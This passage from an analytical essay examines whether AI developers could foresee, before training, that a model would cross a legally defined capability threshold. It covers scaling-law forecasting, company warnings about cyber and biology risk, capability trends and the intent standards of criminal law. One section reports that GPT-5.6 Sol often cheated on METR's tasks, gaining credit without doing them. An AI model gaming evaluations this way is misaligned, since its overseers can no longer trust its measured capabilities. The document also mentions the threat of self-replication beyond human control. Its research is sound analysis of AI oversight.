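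Both results can be right, partly because the two teams measured different things. The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one particular shape, and a task can be predictable without fitting it. Lourie and colleagues count a score that stays flat and then climbs along an S-shaped curve as irregular, but the Apple formula can produce such a curve. The Apple team also measured errors on models it had set aside, while the 39% describes how well a line fits known results.

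Forecast accuracy also depends on the choice of tasks. The 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, the source of many claimed cases of emergent abilities. The Apple team used twelve popular benchmarks and excluded from each fit any small model that scored less than five points above guessing, because such scores are noisy. A developer could honestly apply that rule before a large run, but it would have no data to fit if all its small models scored close to guessing.

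The Apple team did some of its benchmark selection after seeing the results. When it repeated its experiment with C4, a collection of ordinary web text, the models did no better than chance at maths and programming. The team then fitted the formula only to the eight benchmarks on which scores had risen more than ten points above chance. This is a sensible way to study scaling, but a developer facing prosecution can't choose the test after seeing the scores.

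The Apple team also held its recipe fixed, apart from that one change of data. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and some training data, and found different trends on three of the tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one study and changed direction in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Even changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets appeared to give better results.

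Some of this irregularity may come from careless experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the training settings of small models, such as how far each step shifts the weights. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law for loss. With 256 combinations, they found one that stayed accurate for models about ten times larger than those used to fit it. For still larger models, small sampling errors grew, and independent estimates that had agreed closely near the data diverged. Better experiments can therefore improve a forecast, but they do not make it reliable for models far larger than those tested.

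Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report the lowest error over a large set of tasks in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs to learn how scores usually develop. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which convert loss to score with an S-shaped curve. The logistic laws had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu and colleagues gave them the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

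But the network predicts later scores from those in the first 20% of the run, so its forecast cannot show what the company should have expected before training began. The forecast could still matter a great deal if the law forbids making a dangerous model, rather than starting to train one, because the company would have it with four-fifths of pre-training left.

An average error of two points can also make the forecasts look better than they are, because most of the models in this study were small and their scores on some tests barely varied. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from past runs gave an error of 3.9 points, the logistic law gave 3.6, and the neural network gave 2.0. The network improved much more on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, where it cut the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. All the tests were multiple choice, and Hu and colleagues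 warn that results may differ on tasks that require a written answer.

The network's 80% prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores, contained 77.6% of them. Anyone judging the risk that a model would cross a capability threshold needs to know how likely large errors are, but most other studies report only an average error, which gives little idea of this.

### Tests that small models fail

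None of the curve-fitting methods works well if the small models score zero, and a test of serious hacking ability is likely to produce many zeros. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed an early solution that uses fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuned models start to do better than guessing at a smaller size than ordinary models, and that this size shrinks as the number of examples grows. They therefore fine-tuned small models on varying numbers of examples, fitted a curve to the sizes at which the models began to beat guessing, and used it to estimate the size at which ordinary models would do so.

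Researchers tested the method on four benchmarks on which larger public models had already succeeded. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would do better than guessing. That is a small increase in compute, and the method predicts only when an ability starts to appear, while a developer facing a threshold of 75 out of 100 needs to know whether the model will reach that score. For the invented offence, the company would also have to train small models specifically to attack networks to find out whether a large one would learn to do so without such training.

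Developers can also forecast scores using evidence from other developers' models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. The method summarises each model's results on standard tests with a few numbers that represent its underlying abilities. It assumes that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities, and then fits a curve from the abilities to the score on a harder test. With this method, several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve.

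Ruan also predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over several steps, from its results on simpler tests. A company with a finished model could use this method to avoid an expensive test. Before training, the company would first have to forecast the simpler results, and it would need some small models of its own to estimate how efficient its new model family was.

The most accurate long-range forecasts come from a more recent method, which makes the test easier without changing the models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution along with each problem. A hint might be the first 30% of the solution, or the whole solution with half its words hidden. The team used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe, using between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Without hints, scores on GSM8K stayed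 close to zero until 10^22 operations, but with half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%.

The team then fitted a single formula to compute and hints together. Leaving out the terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is:

Score = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = b₁ log₁₀ C + b₂H + b₃

C is training compute, H is the size of the hint, and the three b's are fitted constants. If b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 4, a hint of 0.5 raises the score as much as ten times more compute. The scores of small models with large hints therefore show the curve that large models will follow without hints. To forecast the score of a planned run, the team sets H to zero and C to the run's compute.

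The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The hinted formula predicted this score to within three points using only models with at most a thousandth of its compute. A standard law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute. Over several families of models and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the worst case described, a standard law fitted to two small models predicted a score of nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, because many different curves pass through two points near zero.

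The three-point result depended on favourable conditions. Its hints came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each piece of text the small model wrote. A company training the world's best hacking model would have no stronger model to use, although the simpler hints need only a written solution. The team also trained most of the small models three times with different random seeds. With one seed for each size, the average error over various starting points rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

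The main results also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. A developer does not know before training that the large model will fail too, so without these cases the reported errors give little information about how often the method forecasts success on tasks the large model then fails. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to tasks with many steps by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. This would suit a test of network attacks well, but their own forecasts covered only questions with a single answer.

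### What post-training does to a forecast

Most of these forecasts concern models that have only been through pre-training. A developer would also have to predict the effect of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which software rewards successful attempts at a problem. Developers have been using much more compute for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between two successive OpenAI models, o1 and o3. A forecast based only on pre-training compute would not account for that increase.

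Pre-training loss still helps predict scores after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models given the same amount of reinforcement learning and finds that those with a lower pre-training loss consistently score higher. The relationship becomes more regular as the amount of reinforcement learning grows, and is weaker for models whose post-training used only worked examples. Post-training therefore does not necessarily change how models rank, but a forecaster still has to estimate how much it will raise their scores.

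*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* proposes an S-shaped curve for this lift:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. In a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, a curve fitted to the early part closely matched the final result, but this forecast, like the neural network's, was made after the run had begun.

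The ceiling is hard to estimate from the lower part of the curve. In a hypothetical example, two methods both start at 20% and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 10 units of compute. The second has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its halfway point after 20 units.

| Compute used | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 units | 26.7% | 27.3% |
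| 4 units | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| 100 units | 56.4% | 86.7% |

A developer who stopped at two units of compute could hardly tell the methods apart. With twice that compute, the gap would still be only two points, but at 100 units it is 30 points. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that real methods do have different ceilings, so a developer who adopts a new method can't assume the old ceiling applies.

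*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both an S-shaped curve and a simpler one fit past results almost perfectly. The curves' predictions for maths and average scores were highly reliable up to about twice the compute used for those results. Predictions varied more for programming and planning, which resemble a network attack more than maths does.

Researchers have also tried to predict how larger models will respond to reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-weight model would learn maths. Efficiency generally rose with size, but with equal compute the 32-billion-weight model was ahead at first because it could complete more training steps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its predictions against real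 results at ten times the compute. A full test at a hundred times the compute would have cost too much, so the paper includes only a single demonstration run at that scale.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates what post-training usually achieves, whatever the method. It uses scores for about 7,000 models on six tests. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimates the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed. This upper boundary is more relevant than an average to an offence defined by capability.

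For models trained with 10^24 operations, the estimated boundary below which 98% of models should score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on difficult competition maths and 42% on advanced science questions. Zhang and colleagues checked whether boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. This difference is in the share of models, not in their test scores. The check covered only amounts of compute that the older models had already reached, so it tested whether the boundary lasts over time, not whether it can be extrapolated to larger training runs.

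In maths the boundary kept moving up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run from 2022 to 2026. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion pieces of text takes about 10^24 operations, the amount for which their other estimate was 54%. The two figures come from different calculations and partly different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that new training methods can add tens of points without more pre-training compute. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than maths does, the best attainable score rose from 15% to 52%.

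### Averages are steadier than single tests

Forecasters can predict a model's average score over many tests more accurately than its score on any one test, for much the same reason that loss is easy to predict. If forecasts for twelve tests are each typically off by five points, and the errors are unrelated, the errors will partly cancel and the forecast of the average will typically be off by only about 1.4 points. Errors that affect every test at once do not cancel. For example, a company that overestimates a model's loss will tend to underestimate all twelve scores.

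Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across six tests. Three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the first rose clearly with pre-training compute. An index that combines many tests can therefore rise steadily from one generation of models to the next, even though the parts of a score that are specific to one skill do not.

A legislature could take advantage of this by basing the capability line on the average score across many tests. Developers could more easily predict whether they would comply, but the law would be worse at catching a large rise in one dangerous capability. If a model's score for attacking networks rises from 20 to 80 and its scores on eleven other tests stay the same, its average rises by only five points.

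### One named test and ten times the compute

The hypothetical offence refers to a single test, so the most relevant figures are the errors in forecasting scores on individual tests across a large increase in compute. Few studies have measured exactly this.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law, twelve tests (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 on GSM8K |
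| Standard law, GSM8K (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 10 times | 12 points too low |
| Standard law, GSM8K (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | 13 points too low |
| Hinted law, GSM8K (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |

If the recipe is unchanged and the model is scaled up ten times or more, it is therefore reasonable to expect an error of about 3 to 13 points on a named test. The lower end requires either small models that already score well or a good set of hints. A company with only a handful of earlier models, most of them scoring near zero, could easily do worse, since the median error for standard scaling laws in such cases was 21 points. The company in the earlier example forecast 55 and got 78, a similar error of 23 points. For a model near the line, chance in the official test can shift the score by up to a further eight points in either direction.

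All the errors in the table are for models that already existed when the researchers made their predictions. Unlike a developer planning a new run, the researchers could see which tests had turned out to be informative. The table also covers only pre-trained models answering questions, so a developer would have to add the uncertainty from post-training.

Nobody has established a comparable range for cases where the training recipe changes. In one indication of the difficulty, Hu and colleagues applied logistic laws to families of models with different data and designs, and the errors were about four times as large as for repeat runs of familiar models, even though they used the true loss. Changes to the recipe can raise or lower scores. The Apple models lost nearly all their ability in maths and programming when the team trained them on ordinary web text, while the attainable maths scores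 in Zhang and colleagues' data rose by tens of points as methods improved.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by training small models with the new recipe and refitting the curves. This works for changes planned before the large run starts, but not for a post-training method that engineers invent during the run.

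## Have dangerous capabilities been foreseen in practice?

Developers and outside forecasters have often foreseen that a dangerous capability was coming, and roughly when. They have foreseen the level a particular training run would reach much less often. Several public statements that look like predictions came after the run had started, when the developer could already test part of the model. That timing matters if the law forbids starting the run.

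### What OpenAI warned of, and when

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, internal rules it first published in December 2023. The two upper levels are High and Critical. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help people with only basic training create a biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a High model can attack well-defended systems through zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) or help substantially with complex and stealthy break-ins. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

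On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level in biology. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of the already released o3 to reach that level. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and rated it High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

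The warning came true within six weeks, so it is weak evidence of foresight before training. A product released in July had almost certainly been in development for some time by the middle of June. OpenAI said in the same statement that it runs its biology tests early and regularly during training, so it was probably reporting, at least in part, what it had begun to measure. The warning included no date, probability or model name.

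OpenAI also decided for itself whether the warning had come true. It acknowledged that its biology assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test, and it has worded some later ratings cautiously. In *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, for example, OpenAI describes itself as "treating this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. A company that treats a model as High as a precaution has fulfilled its own prediction, even if the model turns out to be of little use to a novice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a similar precaution in May 2025, after it had finished building Claude 4. It released the model with extra safeguards because of a potential biological and nuclear risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

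The cybersecurity warning of 10 December 2025 had a better basis. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected this trend to continue, so it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Two months later, in February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

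Anyone could check that reasoning against later scores, and it correctly anticipated that capabilities would rise. But planning as though something could happen is a precaution, and a company can take precautions without expecting the event. The December statement also concerned only High, and less than nine months later OpenAI had a model that it considered Critical, a higher level.

That model was Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. Astra was already a working model. Earlier that week, OpenAI had reported that Astra had solved ten long-running mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra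 model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). Some Astra training was still going on around 18 August, and other work was on hold until it met new security rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The August warning, like the June checkpoint in the earlier example, is good evidence of what the developer knew by then, but very little evidence of what it expected when training began.

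OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had taken 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm judgement, and it could test the model throughout that time. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of the answers. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

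OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. But the Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes only these two in detail. The designation seems reasonable, but it depended on judgement as well as measurement, and a defence lawyer would certainly ask how many systems count as "many".

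### Whether Anthropic expected Mythos's skills

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities. They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

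A developer can expect a skill that it never trained for, so a statement like this does not show that the capability was a surprise. Anthropic's engineers were trying to make the model better at programming, which gave them some reason to expect it to get better at hacking too, although they could not have known from that how large the improvement would be.

Mythos Preview was far better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, at turning flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks and came close in 29 more cases. In the system card, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

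An extrapolation from Opus 4.6 would have started from a success rate near zero, where forecasts of test scores are least reliable. A more finely graded test might have helped, and Anthropic had one. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program.

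| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 in total | A handful, counting tier 4 | 10 |

The lower tiers show that the older model could already find and trigger flaws, so the skill was not entirely new. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related model, had scored almost the same as Opus 4.6. Someone with only those two sets of scores would have had no upward trend to extrapolate, and little reason to predict that the next model would achieve ten complete takeovers.

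Carlini and colleagues also recall that Anthropic had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was a description of an existing model rather than a forecast, and a company's description of one model is poor evidence of what it expects from the next. The researchers had spent about a month testing Mythos Preview by the time of the April announcement, so they may already have been working with the stronger model when Anthropic published the remark.

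### Trends in cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, mostly 80% in AISI's work, where length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks, so it would complete 80% of the cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in AISI's tests.

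In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

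The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that cyber capability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the broader field of software engineering, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI models. The table shows how long a hypothetical model family would take at each pace to go from a time horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours, which requires almost five doublings.

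| Estimate | Doubling time | From 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 39 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 28 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 23 months |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 21 months |

All four estimates show models becoming better attackers, so a developer in early 2026 could hardly have claimed to be unaware of the trend. But the differences between the estimates are still large for a developer planning a training run. AISI made its two estimates only three months apart, and they differ by more than a year on when models would reach the eight-hour mark.

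Leaving out any one model changed the doubling time in AISI's February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check shows how much the trend depends on each past model, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend, and the next two didn't. AISI had warned that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. It would be unfair to count the curve as a failed forecast, but a developer who had relied on it would have misjudged those two models.

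It is uncertain how far the two models exceeded the trend, because the test had too few hard tasks to measure their limits. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview succeeded at all of them every time. It did this even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens of text per attempt, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do.

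AISI also tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks, similar to the test in the invented offence. It took over one network in six out of ten attempts and the other, which no model had previously beaten, in three out of ten. An accurate forecast of the earlier version's capabilities could have been wrong about the later version, although both had the same name.

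One METR forecast held. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small steps beyond that model were unlikely to create danger through automated AI research or through a model copying itself and operating beyond human control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR estimated that it could complete software tasks 162 minutes long with a 50% success rate, and found this in line with the trend. The estimate was loose, ranging from 75 to 350 minutes.

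GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also scored 76% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test of hacking skill, up from the 27% an OpenAI model had scored three months earlier. METR had made no forecast about hacking, so this jump doesn't show that its forecast was wrong. But a company that looked only at the general trend would have seen an ordinary improvement, even though the score had nearly tripled on a skill that a legislature might want to forbid.

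### Surveys and expert panels

Independent forecasters' predictions have one advantage over developers' as evidence, because the forecasters publish them before the results are known. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores any AI system would reach on five tests by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

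| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

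These forecasts are impressive for a year in which scores changed so much, although some respondents may have known that o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The largest error, 20 points, was on the hacking test. Epoch AI suggests this was because some respondents relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores, and because many expected companies to avoid scrutiny by not publishing high scores.

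The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Both happened. Epoch AI counts the second forecast as an underestimate, because many respondents doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts. That may be right, but one result can't show that 30% was too low, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

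Professional panels have made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey that asked about a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them soon after the survey closed.

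The experts underestimated how well AI would do, but their apparent five-year error comes from a difference of about three problems. The test's quarterly set has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% corresponds to about two.

Events quickly overtook only part of a later survey by the same institute, although it too has been cited as overtaken. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 3 hours for the public. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for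 Mythos Preview, above the public's median but below the other two.

With more than seven months left, the best model was clearly likely to exceed the experts' figure as well. If horizons double every four months, it would pass 3.5 hours about three weeks later. The survey is more revealing about timing, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened. The panellists were trying to predict a record that an existing model would soon approach, and they still found it hard to tell how good AI already was.

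Most of these errors are underestimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* finds that both groups underestimated AI progress up to mid-2025. Forecasts in the 2025 survey were too low for hacking and computer use but too high for software repair. If forecasts have repeatedly been too low, a careful developer should allow for that before concluding that its next model will stay below a capability threshold.

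### Counting hits and misses

The surveys concern the best score that any company will achieve by a certain date. That is easier to predict than the result of one training run, because if one company's model falls short, another's may not. If five companies each train a model with an independent 40% chance of reaching a score of 75, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. A forecaster could therefore be almost certain that some company will reach that score within the year, and still think that each company will probably fall short.

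Vague warnings cause the opposite problem, because almost nothing can prove them wrong. A developer who sees a 3% chance that a model will cross a dangerous capability threshold and one who sees an 80% chance can both honestly say that they cannot rule it out. The warning then seems justified whether or not the model crosses the threshold. OpenAI was firmer in June 2025, when it said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level, but it gave no deadline, so the prediction could be confirmed but never proven wrong.

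Published warnings are also a selected sample. Companies tend to publish one when a model is close to a threshold and they want to explain new safeguards. Internal forecasts that proved wrong, whether they predicted danger or safety, might never become public. Companies may also have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, or legal reasons to keep quiet. The proportion of public warnings that came true therefore does not show how well developers forecast, so in a trial the prosecution would want the internal documents.

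A fair test would need a forecast registered before every training run, giving the probability that the model would reach a certain level on a named test. If a company gave each of ten models a 30% chance of reaching that level and three did, its forecasts would have been good, even though it had thought each of those three results unlikely. OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores before training had finished. Its public warnings about biology and cybersecurity include no comparable numbers.

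### When testing does not settle the matter

Judging a forecast as a hit or a miss also requires someone to eventually learn whether the model has the capability. For some recent models, the test result depended so much on the testers' choices that different choices could have made the same forecast right or wrong.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model often cheated, gaining credit without doing the task as intended. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways.

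| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

The middle figure is so uncertain, with a range extending beyond five years of full-time work, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR (2026) considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared to assess the model. The first figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

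Under a law that forbade models with a time horizon above 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal if cheating counted as failure and illegal on either of the other estimates. A statute could specify METR's usual rule, which would at least give developers a definite answer. But that rule might be a mistake for a test of network attacks, because a model that breaks into the scoring software instead of the target has still broken into a computer, even though it failed the assigned task.

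The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory.

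The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair basis for comparing companies. If capability means what a model can do when properly equipped, 99.9% is the better measure. A legislature that set a threshold of 75% on such a test would have to choose which set-up to use, and a developer who correctly forecast one score could still break the law if the agency used the other set-up.

In biology, good test answers are only indirect evidence that a model would help someone in a laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial to test whether mid-2025 models helped novices do laboratory work. Of the novices who could use the models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those who could not. So few people succeeded in either group that the difference could easily be chance. The results gave no sign of the large advantage that some people had feared, but they do not show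 that the models were useless.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology to predict the results on wet lab skill uplift before they came out. The superforecasters were more accurate, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

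The trial also makes earlier forecasts harder to judge. In July 2025 OpenAI rated a model High in biology, which by its definition means the model could meaningfully help novices. The survey respondents who gave this a 30% chance look too sceptical if judged by that rating, but their doubts look reasonable given the trial, which tested models from about the same time. The trial doesn't show what later models can do, and a developer starting a training run today has no comparable result for the models of 2026.

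## Could a developer know before training that a model would cross the line?

If knowledge means practical certainty, a developer could rarely know before training that a model would cross a capability line for the first time. A developer could plausibly know this if it repeats a recipe that has already produced such a model, or if it tests a checkpoint partway through the run. A developer that sets out to build the forbidden capability acts with purpose, which does not depend on how likely success was.

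### Setting out to build the capability

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts with purpose towards a result if causing it is their "conscious object". Someone who shoots at a man means to hit him, even from a distance where only one shot in fifty would. A company that tries to train a model to score 75 also acts with purpose, even if it thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, it can be guilty even under a statute that forbids "knowingly" training such a model, because the Code accepts proof of purpose wherever a crime requires knowledge.

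The company's reasons make no difference, because the invented offence concerns only the score. The company could commit it even if it wanted the model to find weaknesses in hospital networks before criminals do, unless the legislature exempted defensive research. The company also doesn't need to know that the score is illegal. The Code makes ignorance of the law a defence only in narrow cases, such as reasonable reliance on an official ruling that later turns out to be wrong.

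A company that aims for 70 to stay within the law, and gets 78 by accident, does not have the purpose of crossing the line. An instruction to make the score "as high as possible" is harder to classify. A jury could fairly infer that crossing the line was part of the aim, because the team would have counted every score from 75 to 100 as a success. A defence lawyer would argue that the team had no particular number in mind.

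Prosecutors usually have to prove a defendant's aims from internal messages and product decisions, and Just Security compares two American cases that depended on such evidence. In 2018 the Department of Justice charged people who ran Backpage, a classified advertising website, with facilitating prostitution. According to the indictment, Backpage had edited advertisements to remove explicit offers of sex for money and coached advertisers on how to reword them. Two officers pleaded guilty, and three others went to trial and lost. In 2014 the department had charged the delivery company FedEx over shipments for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it kept delivering for them after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. Just Security points out that Backpage built its business around lawbreakers and gave them detailed help that was of little use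 to anyone else, while FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers.

Similar evidence would matter for a developer, although both cases were about helping other people commit crimes and a developer makes the forbidden model itself. An internal plan with a target of 80 on the agency's test would be close to conclusive. Training data could be nearly as strong. If engineers built thousands of practice networks resembling the agency's and rewarded the model only for taking them over, it is hard to see what other purpose they had. Ordinary programming data is much weaker evidence, because it also makes the model more useful to customers who write software.

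Publicly stated aims are the weakest evidence of the three. A chief executive who promises "superhuman" AI may be trying to impress investors, and the word does not correspond to any score on a hacking test. The promise would be stronger evidence under a law that explicitly banned "superhuman" AI.

A developer who trains a model with the purpose of crossing the line can also be prosecuted for attempt if the run fails. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person attempts a crime by beginning it with a "substantial step", if the crime then does not occur for reasons independent of the person's intentions (quoted in ICC, 2014). American and English law word their rules differently, but both generally require an intention to commit the crime.

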